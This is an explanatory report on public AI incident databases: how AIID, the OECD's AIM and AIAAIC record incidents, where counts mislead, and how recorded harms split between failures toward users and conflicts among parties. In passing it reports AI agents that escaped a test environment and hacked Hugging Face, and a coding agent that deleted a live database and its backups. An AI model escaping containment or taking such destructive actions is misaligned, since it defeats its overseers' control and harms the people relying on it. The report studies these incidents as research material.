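# What AI incident counts show about failures toward users and conflicts among parties

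## What AI incident databases record and why the division matters

AI incident databases are public collections of *incidents*, events in which somebody alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A *report* is one article, court filing or other document about an incident, and an incident may have many reports. Most reports are news stories. Researchers and policymakers use the databases to learn what goes wrong once AI is in use, and some people count the entries to argue about which harms are common.

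In one such argument, people use the counts to try to settle whether AI mostly fails the people it works for or mostly does damage where people's interests conflict. A common reply is that the counts are skewed because private failures, unlike public controversies, do not reach the databases. Both depend on what the databases contain and how an entry gets in.

### The four main trackers

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, according to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). It opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil-society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit McGregor helped found, now runs the database.

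Anyone may submit a document to AIID. An editor then decides whether it concerns a new incident or should be added as a report to one already on file. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five questions for a new entry: whether there is a specific event, whether the editor can identify an AI system in it, whether the system helped to cause the harm, whether the harm or near harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. For causation, they suggest a but-for test: would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the system? Editors do not try to rule on every disputed fact, which is why so many AIID titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

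One person has contributed more than half of the entries in the AI Incident Database. The contributor table on its *About* page credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, and the numbering had reached 1697 in September 2026, according to the *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page. Anonymous submitters come next, with 156 incidents between them.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Its first phase began in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. It draws on news articles and has so far taken no submissions from the public. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, a news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles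 a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. A small language model from OpenAI removes AI-related clusters that seem to involve no harm or risk of harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article in a cluster, and if most of those labels differ from the cluster's label, the cluster takes the majority label. Another model writes the summary and merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

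The OECD has used this procedure since November 2024 and is relabelling its older entries to match. In early December 2026, its *AIM* page showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times AIID's total, though the two databases count different things.

Charlie Pownall started the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository in June 2019. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began as a private professional project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource. Its submission form, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, still reflects that origin. Reviewers check each submission against the repository's criteria and are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a system's opacity fed "a controversy or backlash".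 A dispute over an opaque algorithm may therefore qualify even if nobody can identify a person it harmed. Jeremy Singer-Vine put the repository at more than 1,000 entries in a description reprinted as beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, but that figure is undated and probably old.

The fourth tracker, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, classifies AIID's reports rather than collecting its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs the reports through a language-model pipeline, built by the company Arcola AI, that labels each incident by type of risk, cause and severity. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the total at 1,600 incidents. The approach dates back to at least April 2025, when Simon Mylius wrote about "scalable" incident classification on the AI Incident Database's *Blog*.

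The MIT tracker misses any incident that AIID misses, and its labels add further uncertainty. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately classified ten incidents from their reports. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After the team revised its instructions, the best model matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five classification schemes. This is encouraging about the model, but the severity labels are still uncertain because the experts themselves agreed only loosely. None of the five schemes sorts incidents by whether the harmed person was the one the system was working for.

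### Two definitions and what falls between them

AIID's editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The OECD defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. That harm must be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD separately defines a *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. AIM's total includes hazards.

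AIID has a similar category, the "issue", but keeps issues separate from incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called their own definition of an incident "eventy", meaning that the harm has to actually happen before it counts. They wrote the paper because, after two years of submissions, the review queue had a backlog of material that described dangers without any such event.

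For example, an AIM entry dated 1 December 2026 covers a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets. The automated summary describes the scenario as speculative, and AIM files it as a hazard. AIID would almost certainly reject it, since Atherton and McGregor list forecasts without an event among their presumptive exclusions.

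The two databases also differ over harm that has already happened. On the same day, AIM recorded the loss of American farmland to AI data centres as an incident. AIID would probably not count this loss, because its editors look for harm that results from something an AI system did, produced or failed to do, and this harm came from the buildings that house the computers.

AIID also accepts more kinds of sources than AIM. Its editors will accept a first-hand social-media post when no other direct evidence exists, whereas AIM uses only news outlets.

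AIID excludes some failures toward users. Atherton and McGregor do not normally count a chatbot's wrong answer as an incident if nobody relied on it, or invented facts if they never leave a private draft. An error that irritates a user for an hour before they catch it is therefore missing by design, and better reporting would not add it. Anyone who says that the databases under-record failures toward users needs to specify whether they mean qualifying harms that go unnoticed or errors that were never eligible.

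### User failures, conflicts and bystander accidents

A *user failure* is a case in which the system fails or harms the person it is working for. In Incident 1424 of the AI Incident Database (AIID), for example, a coding agent, an AI program that carries out software tasks by itself, reportedly deleted DataTalks.Club's live database, the infrastructure it ran on and the backup snapshots. The person who had set the agent to work described the incident in a newsletter whose title begins "How I Dropped Our Production Database", preserved as AIID *Report 7027*. Although the "I" may imply that the user was partly responsible, the category depends on who bears the harm and leaves open how much the user was at fault.

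In a *conflict among parties*, harm arises because one party's use or aims run against another's interests. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists Incident 1482, in which somebody reportedly used an AI-generated voice in March 2026 to impersonate a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam. The *developer*, whoever built the voice tool, may have built it well, and it need not have malfunctioned. The *deployer*, whoever used the tool in this case, was the scammer.

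The third category, the *bystander accident*, covers unintended harm to someone who was not using the system. In Incident 1537, two driverless Waymo taxis allegedly contributed to a collision that injured a cyclist in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025. The cyclist was not using Waymo's software, and no one stood to gain from the crash.

These categories differ from the ones that AIID's editors use. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, failure and security breaches, which describe how a harm came about. Atherton's roundup sorts incidents by theme, and a single theme can include both failures toward users and conflicts among parties. For example, the group for chatbots and personal safety includes two allegations involving the same developer. One is that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the other is that GPT-4o, one of the models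 behind ChatGPT, reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The first is a conflict among parties, since the alleged help went to the user and the harm to others, while the second is a failure toward the user.

Some cases can't be classified with certainty. In Incident 1695, an AI scribe, software that takes notes during a medical appointment, reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. The patient was a bystander if the scribe was working only for the urologist, but this was a failure toward a user if it was working for both of them. The patient had agreed to the transcription, which suggests the scribe was working for both but doesn't prove it.

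### One principal or many

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often starts from one machine and one person. The person is the *principal*, a term from economics for somebody on whose behalf an agent acts. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known formal version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's payoff. The robot does not initially know what the human values and has to infer it from the human's behavior. It can harm its principal by inferring the wrong thing or by pursuing the right thing badly. A machine that serves its principal perfectly can still harm people who want something else. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger treat the case of one person and one system as only the simplest of four, since one person or many may delegate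 to one AI system or many. They argue that the case of many people and many systems needs its own research.

Incident counts offer some evidence about whether people more often meet user failures or conflicts in practice, but they are a weaker guide to research priorities than they may seem. If most recorded incidents were user failures, that would seem to support the single-principal model's focus. If most were conflicts, making AI more faithful to its user would leave most of the recorded harm in place and could add to it. A more obedient voice generator, for example, would help the extortionist in Incident 1482. But Critch and Krueger were writing about threats to human survival, and a tally of scam calls does little to measure those. Bystander accidents don't support either side very well, because a car that hits a cyclist needs to drive better, whoever its principal is. Using counts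 to set priorities also assumes that the number of entries of a given kind reflects how often that kind of harm happens.

### Records built to prevent repeats

McGregor had a different purpose for AIID, which was to show people what can go wrong when they deploy a particular system. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) takes commercial aviation as one model. Airlines and regulators archive and study accidents and near-accidents in shared databases, and McGregor credits this practice with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The other model is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which numbers each publicly known software security flaw so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. In one of McGregor's examples, a product manager planning video recommendations for children would find Incident 1, in which YouTube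 Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and write safeguards into the plan.

In an incident database meant to provide warnings, one well-described case is very useful, and the fiftieth like it adds little. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell editors not to open a separate entry for every post or target in a deepfake campaign just to increase the number of records. This is sensible given the database's purpose, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how many incidents occur.

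Aviation also has specialist investigations and a denominator for calculating rates, both of which the AI databases lack. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that specialist teams investigate aviation incidents at length before the findings enter the public record, while AIID's editors work mainly from what others have published. The 81-fold fall is a fall in a rate, which can be calculated because airlines know how many miles their passengers fly. AIID has no comparable figure for *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, such as conversations with a chatbot or miles driven by robotaxis.

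McGregor has sometimes mixed the two purposes. In the 2020 paper, he hoped that researchers could use AIID to follow incidents "at the population level", for example to see whether those involving policing were becoming more common, and the 2026 essay calls AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms". Journalists have also used it as a measure of harm. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, cited AIID's figure of a 50 per cent yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. The OECD describes AIM more modestly, as an "automated media discourse monitor".

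Atherton, the editor who does most of the collecting for AIID, warns against using it to infer how often incidents occur. AIID gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. During those months, reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and they include 14 of the 25 that Atherton groups under political influence. Nearly all of the Kosovo entries are conflicts among parties, typically a fabricated video or image aimed at a politician, so Atherton's closer search of Kosovo raised the share of conflicts among the new entries.

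## Choosing a database and a unit to count

The available lists of AI incidents differ greatly in length. AIID had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, while the OECD's AIM showed about 17,629 entries in mid-September.

The OECD counted about 18,935 entries in AIM on 10 November and 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of 29 a day. At that rate, a researcher who downloads AIM a month later than a colleague will have about 900 more entries, more than half the size of AIID. The total can also fall. It was 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September, but 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. The cause is unclear, but the OECD is relabelling its older entries, and any that its models relabel as unrelated would drop out.

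### Taking out the hazards

Part of the gap between the two databases comes from the hazards in AIM's total. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. Excluding the hazards reduces AIM's total from about ten times AIID's to about six times.

Hazards can take up even more of a given day's list. The OECD's models had labelled 11 of the 17 entries at the top of its list on 5 December 2026 as hazards. One was a warning about AI from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and another was Tesla's plan to offer autonomous driving worldwide by 2027. Three of the six incidents described no particular event: a surge of phishing in Hungary, a year's losses to AI-assisted fraud in Brazil, and new Chinese rules against insider trading. The other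 three did describe particular events. A South Korean student allegedly cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI, a fabric seller in Vietnam allegedly used ChatGPT to copy a designer's patterns, and a scammer used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for money. Two days of news is a small sample, but with only three such events in 17 entries, it shows that a raw total may be a poor measure of how many events happened.

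A hazard has no victim yet, so researchers can't say whether the harm fell on a user or on someone else, and they have to remove hazards before dividing the cases. But AIM's hazard label isn't always reliable for conflicts that somebody stopped in time. Bank staff and police stopped the man in Taiwan from sending any money, yet AIM's model labelled the case an incident because AI had played a direct part in the attempt. In September, police in Argentina searched the home of a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack, and the model labelled that case a hazard because nobody had come to harm. Filtering out AIM's hazards will therefore remove some averted conflicts and keep others. Both cases could qualify for AIID, whose definition includes near harm.

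### How one story becomes several entries

AIM's software adds articles to an event for four days after first registering it. The OECD warns that an article published later is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". News about AI harm often appears after those four days, since a death may lead to a lawsuit and then a settlement, and each brings new coverage. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about a single incident can appear months or years after it.

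For example, AIM has an entry from 4 September 2026 about OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another, from 14 September, covers escapes by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. A third, from 4 December, reports that the European Commission was preparing to investigate the two companies over such escapes. AIID's editors would normally attach an article about an investigation to the existing incident.

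The OECD checks for duplicates before it publishes a new entry. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model judges whether any of them belongs with the new one. This check misses some duplicates, such as two entries from 4 December 2026 that describe the same fall in Bitcoin's price to below $50,000 after fears that AI would break the cryptography behind it. The four-day window can't explain this miss, because both entries have the same date. An entry can also combine unrelated events. The 4 September entry about OpenAI's agents includes an unrelated lawsuit over the use of news articles to train AI.

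Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect for one kind of harm. They wanted to find out how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the United States came to them for support. They filtered AIM for American cases in which chatbots or generated content had led to death, injury or psychological harm, using a language model to pick out the matching entries. They then removed duplicates and *composite stories*, which are news items about a pattern or a general risk. They also searched AIID. The results for the two years were as follows.

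| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Harms that the AIID entries stand for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

AIM's entries rose almost tenfold, but the individual cases they covered went from one to three, which is too few to show a trend. The much smaller AIID had more individual cases than AIM in both years. The two searches weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a database with more entries doesn't necessarily contain more events.

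The result also bears on the claim that databases under-record failures toward users, because most of these cases are such failures. In AIM, three of them, together with general warnings about chatbots, produced 77 entries, so a raw AIM count can exaggerate how many separate user failures the database holds. Such failures may still be badly under-recorded compared with how often they happen, since Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the relevant conversations number in the millions. Scams and deepfakes may also produce just as many duplicates, in which case removing duplicates everywhere would shorten the list a good deal but barely change each category's share of it.

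### How one entry can stand for thousands of victims

AIID's editors mostly avoid duplicates, but their entries vary enormously in how many harms they cover. Of the 12 matches for 2025 in the self-harm search, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories. One composite story came from an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and another from an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Those two entries account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Depending on the unit counted, recorded harm in AIID tripled, rose sixfold or rose at least five-thousandfold in a year.

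Entries outside self-harm also vary widely in how many people they cover. In Atherton's list of new AIID entries for May to July 2026, Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned over harmless images, while Incident 1477 covers one Florida couple whom scammers tried to charge for a vet's treatment of their missing puppy. AIM has one entry for a romance-scam syndicate in Taiwan that defrauded more than 20,000 people and one for the elderly man who lost nothing.

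How much an entry covers also depends on what the editor groups together. AIID has separate entries for two delivery robots from different companies that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart in March 2026, but only one for a network of investment scams that ran across 15,500 web domains. Both choices suit a database built to give warnings, but in a count of entries the two crashes count twice as much as the scam network.

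Counting victims instead has its own problems. A few enormous entries would decide the result, and their figures come from police, companies or campaigners who count in different ways. Most entries also give no exact figure, so Mengesha and colleagues had their software assign each entry a range. Counting reports would be worse for this purpose, because it would mostly measure how much journalists had written. AIID had received 5,866 submissions for its 1,460 incidents, about four for each.

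Events are therefore the most workable unit for dividing incidents by who was harmed, provided that each event is listed with a range for its number of victims. If conflicts account for most of the events but user failures account for most of the victims, or the reverse, the researcher should report both counts.

Mengesha and colleagues defend using incident counts as lower bounds. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably understates most kinds of harm. This is reasonable for totals, but not for shares. Even if we knew from a database that at least 60 conflicts and at least 40 user failures took place, the true share of conflicts could be almost anything, because either number could be far too low.

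### Incident dates and editorial batches

Each AIID entry has an incident date, which is meant to be the date of the event. Editors add the entry later, sometimes by years. Incident 1476, the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams after a facial-recognition lead in Maryland, dates from June 2021 but entered the database in the May to July 2026 batch. Of the first 122 entries in that batch, only 41 have an incident date within those three months. At least three have no date in Atherton's list. A chart of new entries by month would therefore mostly show when editors added them, and a chart by incident date would leave out a few entries.

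The size of a batch also depends on what the editors searched for. AIID added 101 entries between August and October 2025, 108 between November and January, another 109 between February and April 2026, judging by its numbering, and 148 between May and July. The last batch includes the 15 or more entries from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, at least six of which concern events from 2025, so its size is not clear evidence of a sudden increase in harm. Without Kosovo the batch would have had at most 133 entries, still more than any of the earlier three, but Atherton also mentions concentrations of autonomous-vehicle incidents and of chatbot harms that the press had reported earlier.

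These concentrations skew the balance between failures toward users and conflicts among parties in different directions. The Kosovo search raised the share of conflicts, while the vehicle entries include many bystander accidents and the chatbot entries include failures toward users. A single batch is a poor sample of AI harm because it largely reflects what the editor was reading.

Atherton doesn't regard the Kosovo search as a distortion that needs correcting, because it preserved incidents that were hard to see in international news. The search is also evidence that public conflicts can go unrecorded if the people following them don't read English. AIID didn't have these videos and images of national politicians until one editor decided to look for them. Other small countries probably have similar cases that nobody has collected.

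### Merging three databases into one list

A researcher can combine several databases instead of choosing one. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) does this to build the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus, which it uses to compare incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. The corpus draws on AIID as of 1 September 2026, and on AIM and the AIAAIC Repository as of 8 September.

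AIM needed the most work. A language model first screened its records for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed, which removed the hazards. The researchers then grouped records of the same incident across all three databases, merging AIM duplicates into the matching AIID or AIAAIC incident. They counted each event or continuing episode as one incident, including any lawsuits and investigations that followed. This rule addresses the problem of AIM's four-day window.

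The result was 9,001 incidents recorded since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM. AIM had listed more than 17,000 entries that September, so most of them were removed as hazards, as duplicates or as incidents already in the other two databases. AIID alone had fewer than 1,700 incidents, so AIAAIC probably holds more than a thousand that AIID lacks.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked their main model against a human coder on 100 incidents and found agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. That figure is for labels such as the type of risk and who suffered the harm, so it doesn't show whether the grouping caught every duplicate. The researchers preferred to use the date on which the harm began, but many records don't give one. Of the 1,901 incidents that they could match to company filings, 865 had only the date under which a database listed them.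 Their analysis gave the same results with both kinds of date, a check that any study of trends could repeat.

Merging the databases improves coverage but doesn't cancel out their separate biases. More than two-thirds of the merged incidents come from AIM alone, so any breakdown of the merged set will mostly reflect the news stories that AIM's software happens to find. Breaking down the AIM incidents separately from the other 2,872 would show how much the result depends on them.

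### What a rise in the annual series can mean

AIID's counts also appear as an annual series in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The series shows fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent between the last two years.

AIID's editors accepted more incidents for 2025 than for 2024. AI may well have done more harm, but the count alone can't show that. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. In their self-harm study, they estimated that the number of harmful conversations had risen, though they made up a smaller share of all conversations. The count also depends on the editors' own effort, as the Kosovo search demonstrates.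 Even if harm did rise, the series wouldn't show whether users or other people had suffered more of it, because it doesn't divide incidents that way.

The figure for any recent year is also provisional. Stanford HAI notes that AIID's totals keep changing, including those for past years. At least 37 of the entries that AIID added between May and July 2026 have incident dates in 2025. If the series assigns entries to years by incident date, as the revisions to past years imply, those entries alone would raise the 2025 figure by about a tenth. Late additions mean that the newest year is undercounted at first, so they can't explain the rise.

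Stanford HAI finds support in AIM, where monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. But the two databases are less independent than this suggests. Both depend on the press, and Mengesha and colleagues say they probably draw on many of the same articles. AIM's method also changed in November 2024, when the OECD stopped using older machine-learning techniques to classify events. Until the OECD finishes relabelling the early entries, any curve that crosses that date combines two methods.

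According to AIM's front page, incidents have also fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Some of the rise in AIM's count may therefore come from the growth of AI news in general. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This removes the effect of general growth, but a theme's share can fall while its count rises if another theme grows faster. Similarly, when incidents are divided into user failures and conflicts, a surge in deepfake stories would lower the share of user failures even if chatbots were harming more of their users than before.

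The description accompanying a chart can also affect how readers interpret the counts. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes an earlier version of the Stanford series, describes AIID as tracking "cases of ethical misuse of AI". A reader might conclude that every incident involves someone using AI against someone else, but the page's examples include fatal accidents. The page also says the true number is probably higher because the database relies on media reports.

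### A procedure for counting

These problems can't all be fixed, but a researcher can keep them from deciding the result unnoticed:

1. Choose the unit before looking at the totals. To divide incidents by who was harmed, count each event or continuing episode once, and note the number of victims as a range.
2. Fix the date field. Use the date of the harm to compare years, and keep the date of entry, where the database gives one, to spot batches that came from a single research effort. List undated incidents separately.
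3. Remove duplicates across the whole period, because a lawsuit may appear years after the harm. Searching for the names of victims and companies will find many of them. Put composite stories in a list of their own.
4. Separate incidents from hazards, and decide in advance what to do with harm that somebody prevented. AIM's labels need checking by hand on this point.
5. Record the download date and every filter. AIM lets users download only 100 results at a time, so a long list has to come in pieces, preferably all on the same day.

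## Dividing recorded incidents by who was harmed

At least three teams have each sorted hundreds of incidents by who was harmed, and their results seem to disagree. One found that most incidents hurt people who weren't using the system, one found that most hurt users, and one found that about a third hurt users. None of them used the categories of user failure, conflict among parties and bystander accident, so their results have to be mapped onto them.

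### What the published codings found

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. They included only incidents in which generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, was at fault. They left out the OECD's AIM because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two team members practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and met to settle their disagreements. They could assign each incident up to two harmed parties and as many causes as applied.

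Most of these incidents hurt people who had not chosen to use the system. The most common victims were individuals other than the user, such as the subject of a deepfake, followed by society at large and then individual users. The leading cause was malicious use, which the team found in 198 incidents (40 per cent), followed by developers' collection and use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80), and hallucination (56), in which a system presents false claims as facts. Hallucination was the leading cause of harm to users. The 56 incidents also include cases in which the false claim hurt someone else, so they are not a count of harmed users.

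*From Incidents to Insights* covers AI of every kind. Its authors, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka of the University of Cambridge, downloaded AIID's 962 incidents in March 2025 and sorted the victims into eight groups. The public suffered harm in 39 per cent of incidents, users in 35 per cent and vulnerable people in 34 per cent. The shares exceed 100 per cent in total because one incident can count towards several groups. For example, when a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies, the researchers counted as victims both its users and vulnerable people, some of whom had never used it.

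The Cambridge results vary a great deal with who built the system. Where a large technology company was both developer and deployer, users suffered harm in 76 per cent of incidents. The researchers' list of large companies includes Tesla and the main social media platforms, so this figure covers more than chatbots. Of the 174 incidents they describe as fitting this pattern, 41 are Tesla crashes and many others concern what social media showed people. Where nobody could identify either the developer or the deployer, 80 per cent of incidents involved deepfakes.

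In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incident reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, the paper found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues themselves found nearly the opposite on both points.

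### Whether generative AI explains the disagreement

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology. Velázquez's team looked at AI in general, and Li's team argues that generative AI harms different people in different ways. They cite *Not My Voice!* (2024), in which Wiebke Hutiri, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Alice Xiang found that most harms from speech generators did not affect the user.

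Changes in the mix of recorded incidents also fit this explanation. According to Booth, incidents before 2023 most often involved systems such as autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation, but incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered those three combined. Reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. A sample of mostly older incidents would contain far fewer deepfakes, and so fewer victims who had never used the system.

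But older kinds of AI often hurt non-users too. A facial-recognition error can put a stranger in jail, and a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian. The Cambridge figures allow a rough check of Li and colleagues' explanation. Users suffered harm in about 337 of the 962 incidents. The assumption most favorable to the explanation is that all 499 of Li and colleagues' generative incidents were among the 962 and none harmed a user. The other 463 incidents would then include all 337 cases of harm to users, a rate of about 73 per cent.

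Both assumptions are too generous, because Li and colleagues took some of their incidents from AIAAIC and found that some incidents harmed users. If AIID held 350 of their incidents, and a quarter of those harmed users, the rate for older AI would be only 41 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and AIID may have held some generative incidents that Li and colleagues missed. Still, the Cambridge figures are hard to reconcile with a "vast majority" of incidents harming users, even for older AI. The technology probably explains only part of the disagreement.

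The causes of generative AI incidents also vary with the type of output. Text systems account for 219 of the 499 generative incidents, and hallucination was a prominent cause among them. Malicious use was the leading cause for systems that produce images, video or audio. A list with more chatbot incidents and fewer deepfakes would therefore look more like a list of failures toward users, even if every incident involved generative AI.

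The balance may also have shifted since Li and colleagues coded their incidents. They recorded only one case of self-harm and five of loss of life, whereas Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbot-related self-harm and found 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 alone. A recount today would probably find more harmed users, but also many more scams.

### How the coding rules affect the result

Some of the disagreement probably comes from coders' rules. When a report didn't make clear whether anybody had suffered, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though this had been the wrong decision. Under the same rule, a fake political video that fooled hardly anyone could count as a harm to society. In their data, political and economic harms fell on society in all but one case.

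When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, they kept only the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the harmed party. This favours society over a single user, so it probably skewed the results slightly towards non-users.

Velázquez's classification has a different difficulty, because it is not always clear who is "directly interacting" with a system. Someone who applies for a job through a website that scores applicants is interacting with AI in a sense, but the AI is working for the employer. The Cambridge researchers put such people in a separate group, "participants", who have to deal with AI to do something else. If Velázquez's language models treated participants as users, that would help explain why they counted so many harmed users.

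Who counts as the user can also depend on which system a coder starts from. Li and Bickersteth's *Existing Risks of Generative AI* describes two fraudsters in China who used an app to turn photographs into moving faces. They used the faces to fool the tax authority's facial-recognition check and issued fake invoices, which cost the authority 500 million yuan (about $76 million). Li and Bickersteth count the tax authority as an organisation beyond the end user, because the app was the generative system and the fraudsters were its users. A coder who started from the facial-recognition system would conclude that it had failed the organisation using it. A study limited to generative AI will usually start from the attacker's tool, and that choice alone makes the victim a third party.

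Databases also differ in whom they count as a system's deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that AIID lists the hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers alongside Meta. Their own codebook does not count private individuals as deployers, so they would list only Meta. This matters because in many conflicts the person who deployed the system meant to cause harm.

It also seems harder to code who was harmed than what went wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues had a second language model independently label a tenth of their incidents, and repeated the comparison three times. Agreement between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.76 to 0.83 on who was harmed and 0.66 to 0.84 on who deployed the system. A published share of harmed users should therefore have wider error bars than a published share of privacy violations or security failures.

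### Ready-made labels

The labels that databases already provide don't reliably identify users, so a researcher still has to make these decisions. Allmendinger and colleagues record whether the victim was an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, but an individual in their data may be either a user or a stranger. The OECD lists "consumers" as the affected party in an AIM entry about advertisers in Brazil who used deepfakes of celebrities and doctors to sell fraudulent health products. The buyers were not using the AI that made the videos, so reading "consumers" as "users" would wrongly count this fraud as a failure toward users.

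The MIT AI Incident Tracker's labels for cause come somewhat closer to separating failures toward users from conflicts. They follow a scheme from Peter Slattery and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), which classifies harm by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Intentional harm by a person is nearly always a conflict, but unintentional harm includes user failures, bystander accidents and some conflicts, since a company can hurt people in pursuit of its own interests without wanting to. The share of intentional incidents is therefore best treated as a rough minimum for conflicts, and the unintentional ones still need sorting by hand.

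### Why a harmed third party doesn't prove a conflict

Even if most incidents hurt people who weren't using the system, most incidents may not be conflicts. The Cambridge researchers' "public" group includes both scam victims and people hurt while walking down the street, so its 39 per cent combines conflicts with bystander accidents.

Li and colleagues' breakdown by cause allows a better estimate. All 198 incidents of malicious use are conflicts. Many of the 86 that involve data collection are probably conflicts too, although the developers meant no harm. For example, OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, which went against the interests of the people who made the videos. Many of the 80 incidents of undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as a student cheating with a chatbot, are probably conflicts as well. If no incident had more than one of these causes,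 the three would cover 364 incidents. Conflicts would make up between 40 and 73 per cent of the total, depending on how much the causes overlap and how many of the milder cases set one party against another.

Errors in court filings often harm a third party without any conflict. In AIID's Incident 615, a Colorado lawyer filed a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and the court denied the motion. Li and Bickersteth list both the lawyer and the client as victims. The client had not used ChatGPT, but the lawyer and client both wanted the motion to succeed.

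How to classify other cases depends on a company's motives, which outsiders can't easily check. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. The loss of traffic doesn't show which kind of incident this was. It was a bystander accident if Google was trying to improve its results and didn't foresee the effect, and a conflict if the changes served Google or somebody else at the outlets' expense.

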